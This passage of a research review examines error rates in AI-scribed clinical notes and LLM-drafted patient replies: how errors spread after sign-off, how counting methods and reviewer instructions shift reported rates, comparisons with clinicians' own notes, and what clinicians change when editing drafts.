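For example, a patient said that their throat itched, the interpreter said that it burned, and both notes recorded a burning throat. A clinician who speaks no Spanish can't catch this error by remembering the visit, because they heard "burning" from the interpreter, and they would have made the same mistake in their own note. When the interpreter left out a caregiver's remark that a child was wheezing, one scribe picked it up from the Spanish and included it in the note, which such a clinician could not have done.

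The low error rate for the clinician's words can hide mistakes in what the patient was told. In one visit, the clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave six hours, so the researchers counted no error in either. But the patient had heard a dose that adds up to 6 grams a day, well above the usual limit of 4, and anyone who read the note would have assumed the patient had received the right advice.

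In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having either.

### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

None of these audits counted errors in notes that clinicians wrote themselves for the same visits, so they don't show whether AI scribes have made records worse. Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared AI-written notes with clinicians' notes in a study published in April 2026. They recorded five acted primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared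 to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality, without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them.

The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The AI scribes' notes lagged most on thoroughness, which fits with the many omissions in the audits. Some recordings deliberately included accents, background noise or speech through a medical mask, and The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider with noise and masks.

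A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, researchers scored 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, each with one note by an AI scribe and one by a clinician for the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organized, but slightly less accurate.

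The results may differ because Reddy's clinicians were writing for a study, from a recording, while the outpatient notes came from ordinary practice. Clinicians in a hurry also leave things out. As with draft replies, quality scores don't count errors. In a scribe vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, raters flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The comparisons suggest that clinicians would have made some of the errors in AI drafts themselves, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

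### How an error spreads after sign-off

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how one error in a visit note can reach later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes and the summaries that other AI tools write. If a clinician signs a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that it came up. If the note gives the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it.

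Clinicians were already spreading errors by copy-paste before they had AI scribes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied daily notes from a US intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. Half the text in the residents' notes was copied from elsewhere in the chart. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of the notes against medication records, test reports and orders, and found errors in 149 notes (86%), 521 errors in all.

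Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that left out a prescribed antibiotic. Another 11% were outdated statements. One note still described a patient as improving and coming off dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after the patient had worsened and restarted it. Nearly half of the notes included another author's text, and three quarters had copied text in the physical examination. If a scribe invents an examination and the clinician signs it, a colleague could paste it into the next day's note, where it would look like a second examination with the same result.

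The study covers one intensive care unit, where patients have a new note every day, so errors may spread more slowly in an outpatient clinic. Grattan and colleagues also counted errors in copied text but did not trace how far each one had spread. Sorin and Klang call for studies that follow errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to what happens afterward.

The invented aspirin allergy shows why such errors can be hard to remove. Suppose the clinician signs the note, and a nurse who reads it later adds aspirin to the patient's allergy list. A referral letter repeats the list. When the patient sends a portal message, the model drafting the reply also receives the list and avoids recommending aspirin. The clinician checks the draft against the chart, the best evidence a reviewer has for catching errors, and finds no conflict because the chart now contains the same mistake. The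 patient is now the person most likely to notice it, but may be too ill to correct it if they arrive at a hospital with a heart attack.

An error can reach an order even sooner when a scribe such as Epic's queues orders from the same conversation as the note. The clinician still has to approve each order, but comparing it with the note won't reveal a drug name that the software got wrong in both.

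Errors in patient records could eventually affect AI models too, because developers train medical models on those records. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that future models will increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote.

Some errors stay in the record until a patient finds them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reports findings from Healthwatch England, which represents patients in the National Health Service. One patient's scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. An AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*. Other patients found that a tool had confused similar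 drug names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. These individual reports don't show how often such errors happen, and patients can report only the errors they see and recognize.

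## Why do published error rates differ so much?

Much of the difference comes from how researchers count. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some models make far more mistakes than others, but a rate also depends on whether researchers count sentences, errors or whole notes, which mistakes they consider serious enough to include, and what they tell reviewers to look for.

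The same set of notes can have several error rates, depending on what is counted and whether the count comes before or after correction. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, checked 217 notes that doctors had dictated to Nuance software. A professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the doctor signed it. The signed notes had 0.3 errors per 100 words, but 42.4% of them had at least one error, and 7.8% had an error that could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note. Before anyone corrected the software's output, those two percentages were 96.3% and 63.6%.

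### From sentences to notes

The lowest rate, 1.47%, comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

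The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or about 3.8 per note compared with 0.4. The omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because it is a percentage of transcript sentences, and a transcript has far more sentences than a note.

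Most of these errors were minor. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) as major.

An invented example shows how a low sentence rate can become a high note rate. Suppose a note has 30 sentences, and each has a 1.5% chance of containing a hallucination. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake in one sentence makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance that all 30 sentences are free of hallucinations is 0.985 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 64%. So:

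share of notes with a hallucination = 1 − 0.985³⁰ ≈ 36%

Real errors are probably not independent. A scribe that transcribes a drug's name incorrectly may repeat the mistake in the medication list and the plan, and a noisy recording can spoil several sentences at once. The same hallucination rate per sentence can therefore produce different shares of notes with hallucinations. The example averages 0.45 hallucinations per note, which would affect 15% of notes if each affected note had three, or 45% if each had one.

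The hallucinations in Asgari's study were clustered, with 54 of the 191 found in the 25 notes from one experiment. In that experiment, GPT-4 had to list the facts in the transcript before writing each note. The study's 1.47% hallucination rate is therefore an average over good and bad setups and doesn't describe any one product. Everyone on the research team worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product.

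Researchers who count errors instead of sentences have to decide when two findings are the same error. Fox and colleagues reported 618 findings in their audit of three scribes. When they had a model group findings that a single correction would fix, the total fell to about 265. Another grouping method gave between 352 and 529.

### The same possible errors under two instructions

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their count depended on the instructions they gave their reviewers, which were LLMs. They did this in four steps:

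1. They drew 115 of their 565 notes. Earlier searches had proposed 1,295 possible errors in these notes.
2. They looked up the verdicts that Claude Opus 5 had given on each possible error in the main audit. Its instructions were strict. It had to reject an error if the note was at all defensible, and to reject it when unsure. Reasonable inferences, normal conventions of note-writing and clinically unimportant details did not count as errors.
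3. They gave the same model the same notes and transcripts, with the same settings, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. It now had to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.
4. They compared the two sets of verdicts.

The model upheld 121 of the possible errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. It changed its verdict from "rejected" to "upheld" on 902 of them and never changed it the other way.

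The main audit's second reviewer was GPT-5.5. Fox and colleagues kept every verdict, so they could work out what each reviewer would have reported alone.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
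| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude as the reviewer would have roughly doubled the share of notes found to have an error. Adding GPT-5.5 as a second reviewer made almost no difference, partly because the third model agreed with Claude in about two thirds of the disagreements across the whole audit.

The instruction mattered most for errors that are a matter of opinion, such as a fact placed under the wrong heading. The main audit's reviewers together upheld these errors 4.3% of the time under the strict instruction, while Claude upheld them 88.5% of the time under the lenient one. A misplaced fact is easy to defend because it is in the note, but most reviewers would still want to move it.

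A reviewer can check an invented fact by searching the transcript. For an omission, the reviewer has to decide whether the fact belonged in the note, and a strict reviewer can usually find a reason why it didn't. In the main audit, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of the proposed inventions but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. This helps explain why omissions made up only 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues found, compared with more than half in the audits by Biro's and Anderson's teams. The gap between audits can be small when they are compared by the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4% for Fox and colleagues and 18.0% for Taylor.

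Changing the reviewers' instructions can also change how products compare. Under the strict instructions, the share of possible errors that reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instructions, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped places. A difference between two vendors' published error rates may therefore reflect how strict their reviewers were more than how accurate their scribes are.

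Fox and colleagues report that vendors' own researchers have found similar effects. When Vachhani and colleagues stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as hallucinations, the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Using an automated reviewer, Bergman and colleagues found errors in 24.4% of one product's notes, but clinicians working without it found errors in only 6.2% of the same notes.

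### Which standard is closer to a clinician's?

Neither of Fox's instructions gives the true error rate, because no answer key exists. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict reviewers had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that the audit's headline figure of 31.3% is lower than a clinician would report. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these checks, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The test included no deliberately false items to detect this.

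Human reviewers also miss errors and disagree with each other. Zhou's two annotators each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found in a sample of dictated notes. In a study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about which flagged errors were real.

The method has other limits. Clinicians formally checked only 33 of the 618 findings. The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably added to the count. Fox and colleagues ran the lenient review only once, with one model. That review covered only errors that the earlier searches had flagged.

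The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations:

| Source of consultations | Notes with an error under the strict review |
|---|---|
| UK clinicians with actors | 43.4% |
| Simulated US outpatient visits | 28.3% |
| Scenarios the researchers wrote to include likely traps | 18.3% |
| Scenarios written without knowledge of the traps | 13.5% |

If the researchers had used only the UK consultations, their headline figure would have been more than two notes in five instead of one in three. These problems matter less for the experiment on instructions, because both sets of verdicts are about the same notes. Fox and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Composo, do not name the makers of the three scribes.

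### Compared with what?

An error rate for AI notes is hard to interpret without one for clinicians' notes judged by the same standard. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide this comparison in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, using recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. Suki, a commercial AI scribe, wrote one note for each visit, and a physician wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians from the visit's specialty then rated both notes without knowing who or what had written them.

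The raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They answered only yes or no to whether any inaccuracy was due to hallucinated content, so a trivial invention counted as much as a dangerous one. The 20% rate for physicians' notes suggests that some of what raters call hallucination is ordinary human error or inference. The 11-point gap is more informative than either rate, because the same raters applied the same loose standard to both kinds of note.

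However, the physicians had not conducted the visits, and one physician wrote all the notes for each specialty, so a careless or unusually careful writer could have shifted the result. All the researchers had commercial ties to Suki, though the finding on hallucinations is unfavorable to its product. The raters still preferred the AI note more often than the physician's (47% to 39%).

In one of their 18 experiments, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also argue that their best setups made fewer errors than people do. In 25 notes, one setup produced 3 hallucinations, 54 minor omissions and no major omissions. They compare this with Moramarco and colleagues' count of about one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different reviewers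 made the two counts, and Asgari and colleagues chose their best setups after seeing the results.

A later audit of human-written notes shows that comparison is unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations. Researchers often treat such notes as the correct answer when they score AI notes. All 98 differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered. The notes from the UK collection, which Moramarco and colleagues had also used, averaged 10.7 such discrepancies each, and the US notes averaged 7.1.

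The same team produced this 100% and the 31.3% for AI scribes, largely from the same consultations, but used different standards, so the figures don't show that the scribes are far more accurate. The audit of human notes compared each note with everything the transcript established. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave some of that out, and missing facts made up 56% of all the discrepancies in the UK notes. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the sampled AI notes also had an error.

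### Errors in ordinary human notes

Better evidence comes from researchers who recorded clinicians at work and compared the recordings with the notes those clinicians wrote for their own patients. None of the studies below involved an AI scribe.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) reports on 49 filmed visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. In 34 of the 49 notes (69%), the clinician left out at least one medical issue that the patient had raised. Nearly half the notes contained information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. They think templates, which fill a note with standard text, were a likely cause. Some of that information may have been true, since a clinician can examine a patient without describing the exam aloud.

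The clinicians in that study knew about the cameras. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by sending actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians. Over 105 visits, the physicians left out 455 findings and documented 181 false ones, or about four omissions and nearly two false findings per visit.

Hospital notes have similar gaps. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where junior doctors write the notes while a senior doctor leads. The recordings contained 1,230 points important enough to affect the patient's progress. The junior doctors left 28.3% of these out of their notes and recorded another 4.1% incorrectly. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the doctor wrote that she denied nausea. The most accurate junior doctor recorded 88.9%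 of the important points correctly, and the least accurate 35.5%.

Omissions and mistakes together affected 32.4% of the important points in the junior doctors' notes. In Anderson's audit, AI scribes omitted or misstated 26% of the key facts on average. The units are similar, and the comparison shows that it is not unusual for human notes to leave out a quarter of the important facts. It doesn't show that AI scribes are more accurate, because a junior doctor on a busy ward has a harder job than a scribe listening to an acted clinic visit.

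Some estimated error rates for human-written notes may be too high. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* describes research in which observers followed nine emergency physicians. The observers were not physicians and may have missed some of what happened, such as part of an examination, which would make a true statement in the note look invented.

Clinicians had also finished writing these human notes, whereas the audits of AI scribes mostly examined drafts that nobody had corrected. Even if AI drafts contain more errors than clinicians' own notes, the signed versions of those drafts could contain fewer if clinicians catch enough errors during review. A fair comparison would have clinicians write some notes themselves and review AI drafts of others, then have the same reviewers check all the signed notes against recordings without knowing which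 began as AI drafts. None of the studies above did this.

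## Do clinicians catch the errors in drafts they sign?

Clinicians catch some errors in AI drafts, including serious ones, but most of the research can't show what share they catch. Researchers have usually compared each draft with the version the clinician sent or signed, which shows what changed but not whether the changes removed the mistakes.

Studies with planted errors come closer to answering this question. Biro and colleagues published one on portal messages in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, and Fox and colleagues write that its physicians noticed omissions about as often as objective errors. The studies below had no planted errors, but they show what reviewers change and what they leave alone, and one measured how harmful the final answers were.

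### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at an Indian eye hospital in June and July 2025. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a chatbot for patients. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told GPT-4o what to change in its draft, which produced 432 answers in total. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

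| How the doctor answered | Drafts the doctor changed | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | No draft | 14 of 144 (9.7%) |
| Editing the draft directly | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 7 of 144 (4.9%) |
| Giving the model instructions | 51 of 144 (35.4%) | 5 of 144 (3.5%) |

Doctors who started from a draft gave fewer harmful answers than doctors who wrote from scratch, and raters also found their answers more accurate and complete. Length may explain part of the difference. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, or about a sentence, while those that started from a draft averaged more than 330. One patient asked about complete rest after surgery, and a doctor told them to resume daily activities. Raters considered this answer harmful. It listed no exceptions, though another doctor in the study said that patients should not swim for the first month.

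So reviewed drafts can be safer than unaided answers even if the reviewers miss some errors. We don't know how many they missed, because nobody rated the drafts before the doctors saw them. The seven harmful answers in the direct-editing group could be what remained after the doctors fixed most of thirty harmful drafts, or there could have been only seven harmful drafts, none of which the doctors fixed.

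The researchers sorted the doctors' changes into 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Fewer than one in five changes corrected something wrong or ambiguous, but some of those corrections mattered. For example, one draft said cataract patients should eat nothing for six hours before surgery. That suits a general anesthetic, but cataract surgery is usually done under a local one, and a doctor pointed out that two hours was enough.

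Two doctors can also correct the same error differently. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation. One doctor changed this to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. Another told the model to delete the sentence, which removed the false statement but also the direct answer to the patient's question.

Some advice stayed in even though a doctor had noticed it. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. A doctor who would have said two weeks didn't change it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, though this doctor had read the advice and decided it was close enough. Whether the draft was wrong is also debatable, since surgeons at the same hospital give different timelines. But the patient received advice that their own doctor would not have given.

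The doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft they could edit directly, which works out to about 21 seconds for those they left unchanged. That is long enough to read a typical draft of about 60 words, but it leaves little time to look anything up.

Editing can also add mistakes. The model misapplied the doctors' instructions five times, once deleting the second sentence when a doctor had asked it to delete the third. The software highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these errors.

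This test was easier than a clinic's inbox in one important way, because the questions were general and came without a patient's chart. No draft could conflict with a recorded drug or diagnosis, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the doctors would have caught an error like the one in the earlier Bactrim example, where the draft was sound advice for anyone not taking warfarin.

### When the edited reply follows the draft

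An earlier experiment suggests that a draft can change what doctors tell patients, as well as how they word it. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulation described above, which used invented messages from cancer patients. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages at each stage.

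The doctors also rated the 100 unedited drafts, some of which went to two doctors, for a total of 156 ratings. In 11 ratings (7.1%) the doctor saw a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, said in a statement, *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

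The doctors who gave these harm ratings also edited the drafts, so they could fix any danger they had flagged. The ratings therefore don't measure what reached the simulated patients. If a doctor overlooked a danger, it would probably appear in neither the ratings nor the edits.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as education or an instruction to come in. The edited drafts had a similar mix of content to the unedited drafts, and a clearly different one from the doctors' own replies.

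Compared with the doctors' own replies, GPT-4's drafts less often included instructions to come in, urgently or not, or the clinician's next steps. They more often included education and self-care advice. This difference is worrying because most of the harmful drafts were wrong about urgency. A doctor who edits only the wording of such a draft will pass the error on to the patient.

The drafts also made the doctors' replies more alike. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on content was 0.10 when the doctors wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

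The doctors may instead have read the extra advice, agreed with it and been glad to include it, since a 34-word reply leaves out a lot. The analysis recorded whether a reply told the patient to seek care, not whether that advice was right, so it is good evidence that drafts influence replies but weaker evidence that errors survive editing.

In real clinics, many drafts go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error, and staff choose which drafts to use without regard to errors. Even if nobody corrected anything, only about 19 faulty drafts would reach patients. Low use, rather than careful review, would keep back the other 81, so more errors would reach patients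 if staff used more drafts, unless the drafts also became more accurate.

### What clinicians change in visit notes

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Irvine, is the most detailed comparison of drafted visit notes with their signed versions. It covers 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, from September 2024 to August 2025, with drafts from two commercial scribes. Eight coders recorded what had changed in each of 713 edited passages. Many passages had more than one kind of change, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

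| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deletes a statement that a brain-wave test was not done |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "One pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra becomes "500 mg" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Medical history | 18.9% | Adds an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
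| Social circumstances | 17.8% | Adds that the patient lives with a spouse |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% | Corrects a misspelled name |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" |

Some of these edits look like caught errors. Keppra does not come in pumps, so the clinician who changed that line almost certainly spotted a mistake. Elsewhere, clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit and corrected the side of the body a problem was on. But "cramping" may have been accurate, if incomplete, and a specialist who writes "refractory focal epilepsy" may only be adding precision.

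Guo and colleagues did not have the recordings and did not check whether the drafts, edits or signed notes were correct. The 27.3% for medication is therefore not an error rate, and it does not show how many wrong doses the clinicians missed. The researchers also chose only edited notes, so the sample can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

A larger study at Irvine suggests clinicians mostly shorten drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used software to count everyday and medical terms in 71,173 note sections before and after editing (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*). The signed versions contained 28.1% fewer everyday terms and 29.1% fewer medical ones. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", made up only about 1.2% of the everyday terms clinicians removed.

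Clinicians who shorten a draft note can remove an error without noticing it. For example, cutting a rambling paragraph removes any invented symptom in it. The same cut can also remove a fact that the next doctor needs, creating an omission that was not in the draft.

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. Of the 207 who had enough notes to compare, Cho and colleagues classed 175 as moderate editors, who removed an average of 19 medical terms per section. Another 28 removed an average of 142, which suggests that they were rewriting the drafts. The remaining four had no measured change in terminology in any section. The software counted only medical terms, so these four may still have read their drafts and corrected details such as a dose or a date.

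### Why they make those changes

Guo's group also interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine in January and February 2026 and showed them examples of real edits (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). All 30 used Abridge's scribe.

Accuracy was the least common of the four main reasons for editing. Seventeen of the 30 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 wanted the note to look professional and be easier to read. The 13 who didn't mention accuracy presumably care about it too, but much of the editing has other purposes.

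In the interviews, clinicians described catching serious mistakes. One scribe recorded that a patient had had a transplant, when the patient's spouse had. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the scribe included the conversation in the note. A clinician who was in the room has a good chance of recognizing errors like these. Several clinicians also said that they restored negative findings the scribe tended to leave out, such as a symptom the patient had denied, but they could do that only when they remembered asking.

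Edits made for billing or legal reasons can look just like corrections. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note included how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers want to see this before approving an operation. A clinician who had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" called the wording legal protection. Other clinicians softened statements to fix a real error, where the scribe had turned a possibility into a firm diagnosis.

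These softening edits are common enough to shift the overall tone of signed notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. A cautious doctor might add "likely due to" for self-protection, or a doctor might add it to correct a draft that was too certain, and the edited text doesn't show which.

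Clinicians also keep errors out of the record by leaving out unreliable sections of a draft. At Irvine, they can insert the history, examination, results and plan separately. Guo's group concluded from the interviews that clinicians often either edit heavily or use the scribe only for sections they trust. A comparison of drafts with signed notes will miss errors avoided this way, because it covers only the sections that clinicians chose to insert.

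Clinicians can't describe errors they never noticed, so the interviews miss those errors. Most of the 30 interviewed were also frequent users, with more than 50 AI-assisted visits each, so the interviews offer little evidence about why others gave up on the scribe.

### Why editing is a poor measure of detection

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note with the wrong drug dose. An analyst who later compares the draft with the signed note can see only whether the text changed. The cases below are invented.

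| What the clinician did | What the comparison shows | Is the dose still wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the dose and corrected it | An edited note | No |
| Shortened the history and skimmed the rest | An edited note | Yes |
| Added a finding that nobody had said aloud | An edited note | Yes |
| Read every line but misremembered the dose | An unedited note | Yes |
| Signed without reading | An unedited note | Yes |

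Three of the five notes count as edited, but only one clinician caught the error. Only one of the two clinicians who changed nothing was careful, and the analyst can't tell which.

Additions of the kind in the third row are common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) searched the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 real visits in more than 50 specialties for edits that the scribe's inputs did not support, such as a test result that arrived after the recording ended. An LLM flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one such edit. One of the researchers checked a random 20 of the flagged notes and judged 80% to be true cases, which gave an estimate of about 46% of all notes (0.57 × 0.80).

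That estimate is rough because it rests on a check of only 20 notes, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points lower. It also ignores any notes the LLM failed to flag. Several of the researchers have ties to Abridge, which would benefit from showing that edits don't always mean the scribe made an error. But even if the true share were half their estimate, editing would still be a misleading measure of caught errors.

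Such an addition corrects the patient's record by filling a real gap, but it does not show how well clinicians catch the model's mistakes, because a clinician can add a new test result without reading the draft.

An unedited note is no proof of neglect either, because many drafts, including most of those assessed at UC Davis, need no correction.

To measure how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary practice, auditors would need the recording of the visit, the draft and the signed note. They would list the errors in the draft, count how many remained after sign-off, and look for new ones the clinician introduced. Zhou and colleagues counted errors in dictated notes before and after correction, but neither of the Irvine comparisons checked notes against recordings. Such an audit is impossible at clinics that delete the audio.

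### How many serious errors might remain

Even without a measured detection rate, some arithmetic shows how good review would have to be. It needs a few assumptions:

- A clinician signs 20 notes a day, five days a week, and a scribe drafts all of them.
- 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, as in the UC Davis audit.
- When the clinician notices an error, they correct it fully and add no new one.

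A clinician who signs 100 notes a week would receive about 100 × 0.053 = 5.3 drafts with a serious error each week. The detection rates below are illustrative, and the yearly figures assume 46 working weeks.

| Illustrative detection rate | Serious errors corrected per week | Left per week | Left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 1.6 | 73 |
| 33% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 163 |

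A clinician who catches nine out of ten serious errors would still sign a draft containing one about every two weeks. To sign no more than one such draft a month, they would have to catch about 22 of every 23 errors.

These numbers could be too high for many clinicians. Most scribe users in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues drafted fewer than half of their notes with the scribe, and every figure in the table would halve for a clinician who used it for exactly half. A serious error also doesn't always lead to harm, because a pharmacist, a later doctor or the patient may notice it in time.

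They could also be too low, since the 5.3% excludes any serious errors that the UC Davis physicians missed. If they noticed 70% of all serious errors, the true share would be 5.3% ÷ 0.70, or about 7.6%. A clinician with the same detection rate would then leave 2.3 serious errors a week in signed notes instead of 1.6. At a detection rate of 33%, the same correction raises the number from 3.6 a week to almost 11. The 11 is likely an overestimate, since physicians probably read more closely than usual when grading drafts. But the correction grows as detection gets worse, because clinicians who miss more of the errors in their drafts also report fewer.

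## Do clinicians reject wrong drug suggestions?

Clinicians reject some wrong suggestions and follow others, but there is little direct evidence about drug advice from LLMs. In the most relevant experiment, physicians who had already answered a dermatology question correctly kept their answer about two thirds of the time after an LLM gave them a wrong one. Much of the other evidence comes from older prescribing software or from AI that was not an LLM, so it is only indirect evidence about LLM drug suggestions.

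### What can be wrong with a suggestion

*Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares LLMs with clinical pharmacists and sorts prescription errors into fourteen categories. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand, Borsi and colleagues had an LLM review real patients' medication and found that it gave several kinds of bad advice. The table draws on both papers.

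| What is wrong | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | Aspirin for a patient with an active stomach ulcer | *Human-Level and Beyond* |
| The combination | Acetaminophen together with a cold remedy that also contains it | *Human-Level and Beyond* |
| An allergy | A drug closely related to one the patient is allergic to | *Human-Level and Beyond* |
| The dose | Cutting a patient's ramipril, a blood pressure drug, from 3.75 mg to 2.5 mg a day because two tablet strengths looked like a duplicate | Normand and colleagues |
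| The duration | Stopping the antidepressant amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it | Normand and colleagues |
| Treating at all | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier | Normand and colleagues |

Clinicians can check a visit note against the visit itself, but they have to judge whether a drug suggestion is right for the patient. In the ramipril case, the model correctly identified two prescriptions for the same drug in the patient's record. A reviewer had to know that no single tablet contains 3.75 mg to see that the advice was wrong.

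One advantage of drug suggestions is that once a clinician turns one into an order, prescribing software and a pharmacist usually check it too. Neither check requires having been at the visit.

### How often LLM drug advice is wrong

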